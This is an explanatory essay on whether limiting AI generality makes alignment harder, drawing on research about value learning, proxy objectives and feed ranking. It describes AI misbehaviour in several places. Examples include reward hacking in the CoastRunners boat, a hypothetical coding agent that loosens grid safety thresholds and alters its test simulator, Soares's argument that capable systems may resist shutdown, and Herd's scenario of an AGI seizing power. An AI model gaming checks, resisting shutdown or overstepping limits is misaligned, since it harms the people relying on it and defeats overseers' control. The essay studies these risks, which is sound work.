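# Would limiting the generality of AI systems make them harder to align with human values?

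## What capping generality means, and the objection to it

Generality is the breadth of subjects and tasks an AI system can handle. A chess program may find moves no human would have found, but it has almost no generality because it can only play chess. The language models behind products such as ChatGPT are far more general. The same model can summarise a contract, fix a computer program and discuss a poem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, uses the term general-purpose AI for systems that perform a variety of tasks "rather than being specialised for one specific function or domain".

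Some researchers want to cap the generality of AI systems. This means restricting what a system learns, how well it reasons outside its field, or what people use it for, so that its abilities don't exceed people's control of its goals. The main objection is that a system needs breadth to understand what people want. A model trained on a large share of human writing has some idea of what a vague request means and which ways of meeting it would appal the person who made it, while a model trained only on protein structures has none. If the objection holds, a cap meant to make AI safer would also make it harder to build systems that understand what people want.

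### Alignment and the two stages of training

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, within limits people would accept. It concerns both the system's behaviour, which anyone can observe, and its objective, which is whatever its choices tend to maximise, whether people specified it or training produced it. Nobody can yet reliably determine a large model's objective by inspecting it, so most alignment research checks whether the model's behaviour matches what people intended.

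Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, hold everything the system has learned. Training adjusts the weights a little each time the output is wrong. For a language model, the first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict text. This single task produces a broad system because predicting the next line of a chemistry lecture takes some knowledge of chemistry, and predicting the next line of a quarrel takes some grasp of what people resent.

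A pretrained model continues text, whether or not the result is useful. Alignment training comes afterwards. People rate the model's answers, or developers write down principles, and further training shifts the weights towards answers that score well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model that has only learned the distribution of human text is not directed at any goal, and that later training on instructions and human feedback typically gives it one. Training after pretraining affects ability as well as conduct, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that gains in ability have come increasingly from it. Still, a language model learns most of what it knows about the world, including people, before alignment training begins.

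### Why researchers propose caps

The case for caps starts from the worry that AI systems may behave badly in situations unlike those in training. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, argued in a 2022 essay that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He expects a system's skills to carry over to new domains without its good behaviour.

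His central analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an animal's genes, and this produced drives such as hunger and sexual desire. As long as our ancestors could not reason about genes, following these drives roughly amounted to spreading their genes. Humans then developed general reasoning and eventually worked out what selection had favoured, but they did not adopt it as their own aim, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing.

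Soares adds that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because the same simple logic underlies them all, so a system that gets good enough at some problems tends to become competent at most others. He sees nothing comparable pulling its objective towards the one its makers intended, since good reasoning serves almost any objective equally well. Competence may even weaken the restraints, because staying in operation helps with most objectives and a capable reasoner will notice this, whatever training taught it about accepting shutdown. He imagines a company whose systems follow goals stated in English, let designated operators remove them from video games, and answer moral dilemmas correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then comes what Soares calls the "sharp left turn", when the systems' abilities begin to work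 far outside the training environments and the trained restraint fails. He said in advance that a language model's good answers to moral questions would be weak evidence for him either way, because he expects such answers from systems before the turn.

One species is limited evidence, and Soares grants that human developers, unlike natural selection, can foresee trouble and adjust their training. Experiments on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, test a smaller version of his claim. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports that agents that can do tasks they never trained on often cannot do them safely. It also argues, from theory and experiments, that better training methods may not be enough to fix this, because the link between a task and a safe way of doing it can be inherently more complex than the link between the task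 and any way of doing it.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. A model trained only to complete tasks did more legitimate work on new tasks, but also broke the rules more often when doing so gave it an advantage. Safety training reduced these violations on 24 new tasks, across permissions that differed in wording and in how much they allowed. When the permissions were widened, the safety-trained model used the extra freedom and did nearly as much legitimate work as the model trained only on the tasks. Good behaviour in these tests carried over to changes in wording and permission, which are smaller shifts than a move to a new kind of task, so the two findings are compatible. Both involve much smaller shifts than the one Soares has in mind, to a system that masters physics and biology without specific training.

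The argument for a cap is that if the danger begins when a system's abilities extend beyond the situations in which it learned to behave, developers can try to keep its abilities from extending that far. A system that handles only a few kinds of task also has fewer ways to do them competently but unsafely. Soares does not draw this conclusion in the essay. He looks for ways to keep a system aligned through the turn, or to align it afterwards.

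### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Breadth is only one of the properties that make a system hard to control. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay published by the Future of Life Institute, the physicist Anthony Aguirre separates three: autonomy, or independence of action; generality, or breadth of scope and adaptability; and intelligence, or competence at cognitive tasks. He proposes that governments keep companies from building systems that combine all three at or above the level of top human experts, partly through hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI. In May 2026, researchers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They adopted the same division and illustrated it with familiar machines. The table combines their examples with one of Aguirre's.

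| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence at its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic lawn mower | high | low | low |
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | low | low | high |
| Small language model | low | high | low |
| Future self-driving car, better than any human driver | high | low | high |
| Aguirre's "full" artificial general intelligence | high | high | high |

The Singapore group judged that a self-driving car would pose a negligible risk of escaping human control because it could do nothing but drive. That judgement concerns how much a system could do if its goals were wrong, not whether its goals are right. A car that saves a few seconds by frightening cyclists is badly aligned but still containable. Advocates of caps mostly care about containment, while the objection to caps concerns whether a system's goals are right.

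In *Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to build instead, Aguirre considers systems that are high in only one trait the least problematic. He thinks systems that are high in two have wider uses but higher risks, and will take major efforts to manage. He would still allow quite general systems that only answer questions. Capping generality is therefore one way to avoid the dangerous combination, and limiting autonomy is another.

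Generality is also a matter of degree. The Singapore group used AlphaFold as its example of a narrow system, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a successor, AlphaFold 3, among general-purpose systems because people can adapt models of protein structure to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind and design new peptides. A cap has to set a level on this scale, and sensible groups of experts can disagree about which side of it a system falls on.

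### Limits on learning, on reasoning and on use

Proposals that go under the name of capping differ in what they take away, and the force of the objection depends on the difference.

A cap on learning keeps material out of training. For example, a developer who does not want a language model to help anyone make a biological weapon can remove texts about dangerous pathogens before pretraining. Several groups have tested this method, called data filtering.

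A cap on reasoning leaves a system competent in its field but weak outside it. Bengio and colleagues mention distillation as one way to build a narrow system. The developer trains a smaller model to reproduce a general model's performance on a single task, such as reading medical scans. The smaller model can learn that skill without gaining the general model's ability to work through unfamiliar problems.

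A cap on use restricts what a system may do without changing its knowledge or reasoning. Bengio and colleagues suggest confining an agent's actions to its specialised domain, such as the robotic equipment in a drug-discovery laboratory. The agent could send commands only to that equipment, however broad its knowledge of the world. Bengio and colleagues would also check such agents with what they call Scientist AI, a system that predicts and explains without pursuing goals.

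A cap on use directly lowers a system's reach, meaning how much of the world its outputs can change, but a cap on learning may barely reduce it. A model that knows only electrical engineering and runs a national power grid is narrow, yet its mistakes could cause a nationwide blackout. Bengio and colleagues also warn that several narrow systems might collude, in which case limiting each one would not limit the group.

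### The objection, step by step

The objection compares two systems that are equally powerful in one field, one with a cap on its generality and one without. Their power has to be equal because a weak system does less damage than a strong one for reasons unrelated to alignment. Narrow systems can be powerful. AlphaGo, for example, beat the best human players of the board game Go.

1. To act on people's intentions, a system has to represent them. Something in it must predict what people want, approve of or consider wrong, an ability that goes here under the name of value understanding. This is a claim about alignment in general, so it applies under every kind of cap.
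2. The representation comes from broad knowledge and general reasoning. The part about knowledge concerns caps on learning, and the part about reasoning concerns caps on reasoning. Caps on use are not affected.
3. A cap removes the representation. A cap on learning does so if the missing material carried it. Under a cap on reasoning the system may still hold the relevant facts and fail to apply them to a case it has not met. A cap on use removes nothing.
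4. A capped system is therefore harder to align than a general one of equal power in its field. This follows, if the earlier steps hold, for caps on learning and on reasoning, and not for caps on use.

The first two steps have respectable support. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that to work with us in our world, machines will need the basic knowledge of it that underlies our own thinking and the ability to apply that knowledge to new situations, which she found they lacked. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats much of that gap as already closed. Its example is a household robot. It is easy to write a measure of success for cleaning a room, but people want the room cleaned "subject to common sense constraints", which an older literature assumed engineers would struggle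 to spell out. A language model can already infer that a sweet wrapper on the floor is less likely to belong to anyone than a mobile phone is, without being taught that fact separately. On this view, if a model were trained on a narrower range of text, somebody would have to add the constraints back one at a time.

Step 1 is not settled. In *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024), Khamassi and colleagues say it is still debated whether alignment requires understanding. They favour systems with internal models of what their actions cause, since judging whether an action is desirable partly depends on knowing its effects. But they also expect a system that reasons more as humans do to make more errors than a merely statistically efficient one in some well-defined situations, the kind that designers of narrow systems hope to stay within.

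The wording of a proposal matters most at step 3. A language model that has never read about pathogens has still read novels, court reports and advice columns, and there is no obvious reason it should be worse at guessing what a user wants. The objection applies much more strongly to a system trained only on driving data, which has read none of these, though both systems have limits on what they learn. Aguirre concedes that narrow systems, because they are narrow, may have weaknesses in unusual cases or weaknesses an adversary could exploit.

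Anyone who shares Soares's worry about abilities that spread beyond the training environment faces a tradeoff. Caps on learning and reasoning target those abilities, but they are also the caps the objection applies to. A cap on use leaves the general model intact, so it avoids the objection, but safety then depends entirely on the restrictions holding.

Defenders of caps reply that understanding values is different from caring about them, so a general system may predict human wishes perfectly and still choose its actions for other reasons. They also argue that a system with a limited job may need far less understanding of people to do it acceptably.

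## How much a limited system needs to know about human values

People who give instructions leave most of what they want unsaid. Someone who asks a removal firm to empty a flat by noon doesn't tell the movers not to throw the furniture out of the window. Human helpers fill in the rest from their knowledge of people. A system without that knowledge will sacrifice anything the instruction omits if doing so gets it more of what the instruction names. How much a limited system needs to know about people therefore depends on how much it could destroy in this way.

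### What an instruction leaves out

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a person in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The person has an "Outcome Pump", a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. It doesn't accept English, so the person tells it to get the mother as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. A rule against explosions doesn't help, because she then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each new rule prevents one harmful outcome but leaves countless others possible. Yudkowsky concludes that there is no safe wish "smaller than an entire human morality".

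Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump has enormous power over events but almost no knowledge of people. He distinguishes genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent" from genies for which no wish is safe, and a capped system is an attempt to build the weaker kind. In May 2024 he added a note saying that his essay on the Outcome Pump concerns what a powerful system would have to want, not what it could predict. A system's goal may therefore leave out something people value because the system doesn't know about it, but a system may also know about it and disregard it.

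OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a real and much milder case. An agent learned to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error towards a score. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

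The score was a proxy objective, a measurable substitute that captures only part of what people want. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on such a measure without doing the intended task. General models that know far more about people also do this, so ignorance can't fully explain it. In the boat race, though, a little knowledge would probably have been enough to prevent it. Clark and Amodei suggested having the agent copy human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race, and thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling.

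They also suggested training on many similar games, so that the agent could infer that the point of a race is to finish it. This illustrates the case for breadth, since wider experience supplies common sense that the score doesn't capture. But it can also teach the wrong lesson. Clark and Amodei warned that an agent trained on racing games, where leaving the road has minor consequences, might conclude that leaving the road doesn't matter when the stakes are higher. Their own agent did no harm because it could act only within a video game.

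### When omissions cost without limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such an omission becomes disastrous. They model the world as a list of attributes that a person values, where more of each is better, but limited resources mean that the attributes can't all increase forever. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step, within the resource limit, to raise the proxy as high as it can.

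Under the following conditions, a robot given any proxy of that kind eventually pushes the world's true value below any chosen level, however low.

- The objective stays fixed and the robot pursues it all the way.
- For every level of value, the states that are both possible and worth at least that much form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, if the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable.
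- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If it has a floor that people could live with, the loss stops there.

The second condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. As each extra unit of a good adds less value for the resources it uses, a trade that was worth making at first becomes a bad one. The result depends on the robot having no limit on how far it can optimise, but not on how it optimises or which attributes the designer chose to include.

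### Twelve units and three goods

Suppose someone splits twelve units of a resource among three goods, and the true value of a split is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts. Each good has diminishing returns, since going from one unit to two adds as much value as going from four to eight. The best split is four units each. Now suppose a system can move units among the goods, but its objective counts only the first two.

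| Split | The system's own score (first two goods) | True value (all three) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 4) | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| (5.5, 5.5, 1) | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| (5.99, 5.99, 0.02) | 3.58 | -0.33 |
| (4.5, 4.5, 3), if it may take at most one unit from the third good | 3.01 | 4.11 |

Without a limit, the system's score rises at every step. From the second row to the third, it increases by 0.17 while true value falls by 3.74. True value has no minimum, because the logarithm of an amount becomes ever more negative as the amount approaches zero.

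The one-unit limit keeps the drop in true value to only 0.05, even though the system still doesn't know that the third good matters. The person who sets the limit doesn't need to know what the third good is either, since a rule that the system may move one unit in total would have the same effect.

But the size of the bound depends on the starting point. If the third good had started at one unit, the same allowance would let the system take all of it, and the loss would be unbounded. Whoever sets the limit therefore has to know roughly how much people can spare of the things they depend on. From some starting points, a system with a crude objective can do real good for a while. For example, from a split of (2, 2, 8), worth 3.47, moving one unit from the third good and sharing it equally between the first two raises true value to 3.78, because those two were scarce.

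Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every attribute missing from its objective exactly as it was. Any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, but they consider this remedy hard to enforce across a large and unknown set of attributes. Limiting a system's reach is a cruder version that tolerates some loss and doesn't require a list of the attributes. The second remedy is for people to keep revising the objective so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. This works as long as the robot wastes nothing, changes the world no faster than people can react, and doesn't stop them from revising the objective. The robot then doesn't need full knowledge of human values, because people supply what it needs through their revisions.

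### How much a powerful system would need to hear

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information it would take to specify a safe objective for a system that nobody had limited. It considers objectives that are based on outcomes and that the designer fixes in advance. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its objective depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid moves closer to a catastrophic blackout while the measured results improve.

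Designers can patch any single failure of this sort once they notice it, but the number of possible failures is a problem. The designer has to give the system enough information to identify many safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable. The total is at least roughly the information needed to identify one outcome multiplied by the number of outcomes. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might run to millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured them.

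The proof assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. In a second version, the system can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be enormous. But supporters of the objection expect broad knowledge to help a system carry a judgement from one case to a quite different one. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence about a system that has broad knowledge than about one that lacks it.

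Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for limited systems, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can convey, there is some objective and some level of optimisation that does better than acting with no information, provided that some uninformed ways of acting are better than others. The proof doesn't tell designers how to find that level. It also concerns limits on how hard a system optimises, such as stopping training early, so it gives no assurance about a system that covers only one subject but optimises it very hard.

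In *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected true score. When a system can choose among all possible behaviours, including random mixtures of them, only trivial proxies are unhackable. When it has a finite set of behaviours, non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist, so restricting what a system can do makes a simple objective easier to get right.

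### Protein structures and driving

These results suggest that a system's need to know about human values grows with its reach and depends much less on the breadth of its knowledge. Programs that predict protein structures need to know almost nothing about values. Their developers want the predicted positions of atoms to match laboratory measurements, and training rewards something very close to this. The output is a file that changes nothing until a scientist acts on it, and people decide which proteins to study and how to use the predictions. Someone could use a predicted structure to cause harm, but moral knowledge inside the program wouldn't prevent this unless the program could also refuse requests.

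Driving requires more knowledge of human values. The instruction "reach the destination quickly" leaves out pedestrians, the passenger's comfort and the space a cyclist needs to feel safe. Designers can write some of this down, as traffic law already does, and a system can learn much of the rest from human drivers. It has to anticipate that a child may follow a ball into the road, but it doesn't need to know what its passenger wants out of life. Any one mistake also does limited damage because the car operates only on the road. That limit weakens when thousands of cars run the same software and make the same mistake in the same situation, so a system's reach has to be counted across all its copies.

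### Narrow and ambitious value learning

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes this difference in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. In ambitious value learning, an AI system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. It might adopt plans quite different from the person's own if it judged that they served those preferences better. In narrow value learning, the system learns the smaller goals a person is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone or fixing a bug without introducing new ones.

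Christiano thinks ambitious value learning is hard partly because people are uncertain and inconsistent about questions such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others. It also requires judgements about situations nobody has faced. Narrow value learning avoids most of these difficulties, since a system does well enough if it matches a human's choices and makes changes that people would readily recognise as improvements.

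Rohin Shah (2019), in *What is narrow value learning?*, defines the narrow kind slightly differently, as producing the behaviour people want in some limited domain without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances. The simplest method is imitation, which limits the system to its teacher's level. Learning from people's preferences between behaviours can go further, because a supervisor can often judge behaviour she couldn't produce herself. Shah points out that such methods can produce wanted behaviour without explicitly representing preferences. This counts against the first step of the objection, that a system must represent people's intentions to act on them. But he adds that any method that scales to human intelligence will have to infer preferences, perhaps implicitly. For a driving system, imitation may well be enough.

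Christiano doubted that narrow learning would suffice in the long run, because a clever enough machine would make much better plans than humans, and people would want to use those plans even when they couldn't easily check them. He defended the approach by arguing that many useful goals are narrow, including "remaining in effective control of the AI systems I deploy". A system could use its full abilities to pursue these goals while its users worked out what they wanted from the far future. It would still need a sound grasp of what "control" means to people, so narrow learning reduces how much a system needs to know about human values but doesn't remove the need.

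### The social media feed

The software that ranks posts in a social media feed predicts what each user will do next. This takes no understanding of politics or friendship, yet the software's choices shape what millions of people see every day. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for two minutes. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example, a feed's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two into the objective because the others are harder to measure. In the model, the feed's true value to its designers rises at first as the system optimizes this objective, then levels off and falls.

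In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues looked for this kind of omission on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten posts that the engagement ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. Users rated the posts in random order. Compared with the most recent posts, those the engagement ranking chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Users felt worse about their political opponents after reading them, and they did not prefer the political posts the ranking picked.

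The study measured reactions to a handful of posts on Twitter, before it became X, so it shows the immediate effects of leaving out some of what users value, but not whether this does lasting damage. It also shows that asking users what they value is only a partial remedy. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by users' stated preferences, they found less anger and hostility, but possibly more content that confirmed what users already believed.

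Designers can add some of the missing values directly. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a redesigned feed. The redesigned feed pushed down toxic posts and extremely frequent posters, and favoured posts likely to lead to constructive dialogue. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months. The redesigned feed cut exposure to toxic content, and users enjoyed the platform as much. That improvement needed only a fairly short list of additions. But judging which posts are toxic or constructive takes some understanding of people, so some researchers now use language models to re-rank feeds.

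Ignorance of human values explains only part of the failure. Most platforms earn their money from advertising, which depends on getting users to view or click on as many adverts as possible (ProMarket, *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media*, 2025). Engagement is therefore a rather good proxy for what the company wants, though a poor one for what users want. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman, and found that the companies knew their design was dangerous (Duffy, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, 2026). Both companies dispute the verdict, which concerned one person's case and the design of the platforms, not just their ranking software. If the jury was right, the people who set the ranking system's objective had access to the knowledge it lacked.

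The feed supports the objection in one respect, because a narrow system with wide reach needs to know more about human values than it learns in training. Making the system more general is one way to close that gap, but a platform can also reduce the feed's reach, for instance by letting users switch to chronological order, as Twitter did.

### Following instructions as an easier target

Developers of more general systems may be able to avoid specifying human values at all. Seth Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, argues that developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) should aim for a system whose central goal is to do what its users mean by their instructions, and to check with them before doing anything consequential. He compares it to a good employee, who won't ruin sales of one product when asked to raise sales of another,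 and who will ask before clearing the boss's calendar even when certain that the boss secretly wants a holiday.

Herd considers instruction-following an easier target because nobody has to settle ethics first. Mistakes are also easier to fix, since following instructions includes stopping on command, and users can ask the system how it would interpret an order before they give it. The omission problem shrinks because the system, like a human helper, asks about what the instruction left out.

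Herd warns that a system that took instruction-following to extremes might seize power to make sure it could carry out every future command, or kill its user after the first order so that nobody could interrupt the work. Instruction-following also leaves power with whoever gives the instructions, which he thinks makes struggles over control worse. He expects the approach to work only if AI systems improve slowly enough for people to notice and correct errors.

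The proposal also relies on the system understanding what people mean, an ability that some caps would remove. Herd estimates that current language models understand this more than 90 percent of the time, though he cites no measurement. A system that takes orders in ordinary language has to know what people usually mean by them, but a protein program doesn't need this ability because nobody gives it open-ended orders.

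## How broad training gives a model knowledge of human values

Assistants that take open-ended requests learn what people mean mostly in pretraining, from a very large and varied body of human writing. The argument that limiting generality would make alignment harder assumes that this breadth is necessary, or at least that nobody has an easier substitute. There is fairly good evidence that reading about people teaches a model what people want and condemn. There is much weaker evidence that breadth of any kind does so, and some questions about human values can't be settled by observation.

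### Doing what people mean

In *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (Quanta Magazine, 2022), Melanie Mitchell recalls learning to program on a machine with a command called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". When a user typed DWIM after an error, the machine guessed the intended command, often correctly. Mitchell sees alignment as a larger version of the same problem. She gives the example of a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop hitting the furniture. He rewarded it for speed and penalised it whenever its front bumper struck something, so it learned to drive backwards.

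Some researchers hope that machines will learn human values by watching people and taking their feedback, roughly as robots have learned to do backflips. Mitchell thinks that kindness and truthfulness are much harder to learn. People want an assistant to be truthful but also to hold back to protect someone's privacy, avoid an insult or keep somebody safe, and nobody can list all the exceptions. She concludes that a machine needs humanlike concepts before it can learn ethical ones, and considers this the most important open problem in AI. She also doubts that developers could build a general intelligence first and add its goals later, because in humans intelligence is closely connected to goals and culture. Her evidence for this comes from human psychology, and it is hard to know how far it applies to machines.

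*Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* makes Mitchell's requirement more specific. Khamassi and colleagues call alignment strong when a system understands human values, can reason about what others intend, and can represent the effects of actions. A weakly aligned system behaves acceptably without that understanding. Weak alignment may be enough for privacy, since a developer can list the kinds of personal data a system must not disclose. It is less likely to be enough for dignity, because people have not agreed on a list of the ways to violate it.

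Khamassi and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in 2023 and 2024. In one question, a policeman in nineteenth-century South Africa orders an Indian man off the pavement, and the chatbot has to judge whether he violated the man's dignity. All three chatbots answered this question and two similar ones correctly. Four other scenarios put dignity or well-being at risk without mentioning either. Of the twelve combinations of chatbot and scenario, one was a clear success and two had mixed results. The chatbots could define dignity and apply the idea when a question pointed to it, but they mostly failed to notice by themselves that it was at stake. The test was small and the chatbots are now old, but a much larger experiment on models from 2024 and 2025 found a related weakness.

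Khamassi and colleagues do not apply this requirement to alignment in which a system only has to pursue the objective its operators had in mind. They say this takes an understanding of the task but no knowledge of human values. The exception matters for narrow systems such as an aircraft's autopilot, which makes its calculations without any representation of the passengers.

### What predicting text rewards

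Khamassi and colleagues remark that human language is made for expressing right and wrong, which helps explain why a network trained only to predict text would learn about values. Suppose the training text contains this story: "Anna told Tom in confidence that she was ill. By evening Tom had told the whole office. When Anna found out, she was furious." Given everything up to the last word, the network assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next word. A network that has learned only which words tend to follow "she was" might give "furious" a probability of 0.02, for a penalty of 3.9. A network that gives it 0.3 has a penalty of 1.2. These probabilities are invented, but the penalty is the standard one, and training adjusts the weights to lower it.

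To get from 0.02 to 0.3, the network has to use unstated facts: Anna wanted secrecy, Tom knew that she did, and people regard breaking a confidence as a betrayal that justifies anger. If "in confidence" were changed to "and asked him to let everyone know", the words just before the blank would stay the same, but "furious" would become unlikely and "grateful" or "relieved" likely. A network can predict both versions well only if something inside it keeps track of what Anna wanted.

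A network could memorise one story about a broken confidence, but broken confidences also turn up in divorce cases, spy novels, advice columns and staff handbooks. The network has a limited number of weights, and a single reusable pattern lowers the penalty on all of these texts using fewer weights than memorising each one. This is the main reason to expect that training on varied writing about people gives a model an understanding of human values. Writers also disagree about values. One columnist admires a whistleblower whom another calls a traitor, so the network predicts best if it learns who approves of what. It therefore learns the values of many kinds of people, including cruel ones, and it can predict a bigot's next sentence without sharing his views.

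This argument is incomplete because training rewards correct predictions however the network arrives at them. When a superficial clue predicts the next word as well as a person's intention does, training doesn't favor using the intention. Khamassi and colleagues go further and doubt that a system can learn a value like dignity from written descriptions at all, since people learn it by discussing stories, myths and personal experiences. But pretraining data contain many such conversations, and it isn't obvious what a system loses by reading them without taking part.

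### Reading behaviour with the wrong concepts

Mitchell's claim that concepts come before values has a mathematical version. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, work with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner watches someone act and infers what rewards that person is pursuing. In the usual method the learner applies Bayes' rule:

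P(rewards | path) = P(path | rewards) × P(rewards) / P(path)

The learner estimates how likely a path is under a given set of rewards by working out what a good planner with those rewards would do. It normally assumes that the person plans with a correct picture of the world. Rane and colleagues drop this assumption. Their learner jointly infers the person's rewards and the simplified picture, or "construal", that the person used to plan.

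In one example, Alice wants a coffee. She prefers a bakery, but it is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building, and she doesn't know the building is unlocked. She goes to a fast-food restaurant instead. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

Rane and colleagues take from earlier work a limit on how much this mistake can cost, measured by the difference in performance between a learner that allows for construals and one that doesn't:

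gap ≤ [γ × Rmax / (1 − γ)²] × d

Rmax is the size of the largest reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to each future step relative to the one before. The mismatch d measures how much the person's picture and the real world disagree about what will happen next, for the action where they disagree most. It runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 2. If Rmax is 1, γ is 0.9 and d is 0.1, the limit is 9, when no behaviour can earn more than 10 in total. The formula gives the largest possible loss, and actual losses may be much smaller, but it shows that a small conceptual error can do great damage when a system plans far ahead.

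Rane and colleagues demonstrated the error in a simulation. Simulated people walked through three small grids towards a pink or a yellow goal, and some failed to notice shortcuts through the obstacles. A walker who preferred pink but overlooked the shortcuts could reach pink in only one of the three grids. The standard learner confidently concluded that this walker preferred yellow, while the learner that also considered construals correctly inferred a preference for pink. So did 70 percent of 100 human participants who watched the same paths, and at least 98 percent judged the three easier cases correctly. The simulation was simple, and the researchers had told their learner in advance which feature people might overlook, whereas real situations have countless such features.

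Alice's observer has a complete map of the city, and it fails because it assumes that she has one too. Some knowledge of how people overlook things would have helped it, whereas more knowledge of streets and buildings would not. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) makes the same case without the mathematics. Drawing on philosophy and cognitive science, it argues that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can try to align their values.

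### Which actions resemble each other

Concepts also determine how a lesson about one action carries over to another. A robot that gets a scolding for stealing sweets should conclude that stealing a phone is wrong too, and it will do so only if it regards the two as similar. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, study a learner that rates a new action by its similarity to actions that people have already rated. In a simple case there are two rated actions, the new action is equally similar to both, and the prediction is

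c × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p)

where y₁ and y₂ are the known ratings, p is the similarity between the two rated actions, and c is their similarity to the new one.

Suppose two learners are told that people rate stealing sweets at −2 and taking a coin from a till at −3, where 0 is neutral, and both assume a correlation of 0.6 between those ratings. The first learner sees stealing a phone as closely related to these acts, as people do. It assumes a correlation of 0.8 with each and predicts a rating of −2.5. The second sees little connection, assumes a correlation of 0.1, and predicts −0.3, which treats the theft as almost harmless.

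Wynn and colleagues tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi after the ride. They recruited 400 people, half to judge how similar pairs of actions were and half to rate the actions on ten scales, including morality, fairness, honesty and loyalty. A simple learning program then used similarity judgments from one of 20 language models. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose from a handful of actions and received a score based on how people had rated its choice. It learned on 25 of the actions and then had to choose among the other 25.

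The program did better on untried actions when the model's similarity judgements were closer to people's. The correlation between human-likeness and average score was 0.63 for morality and positive for eight of the other nine scales. The exception was how difficult an action is, perhaps because difficulty depends on the person. In a control experiment, the program used a similarity measure based on the number of characters in each description instead of the language models' judgements. When choosing among untried actions, it picked one with a morality rating below the midpoint 438 times in 1,000, compared with 18 times for a program that used human similarity judgements. In separate simulations, a learner did worse than a method that ignored similarity when its similarities were far enough from the right ones.

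These results support the objection, since they show that humanlike concepts make values quicker and safer to learn. Whether more general models have more humanlike concepts is less clear. GPT-4 came closest to people's similarity judgements, with a correlation of 0.40, followed by GPT-4o at 0.36. But GPT-3.5, a chatbot with wide knowledge, scored only 0.15, well below several small models that do little except measure how close two sentences are in meaning, the best of which scored 0.31. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Wynn and colleagues asked the GPT models to state each similarity as a number but calculated the small models' similarities from their internal representations. All the human ratings also came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the 50 actions came from a single collection about justice.

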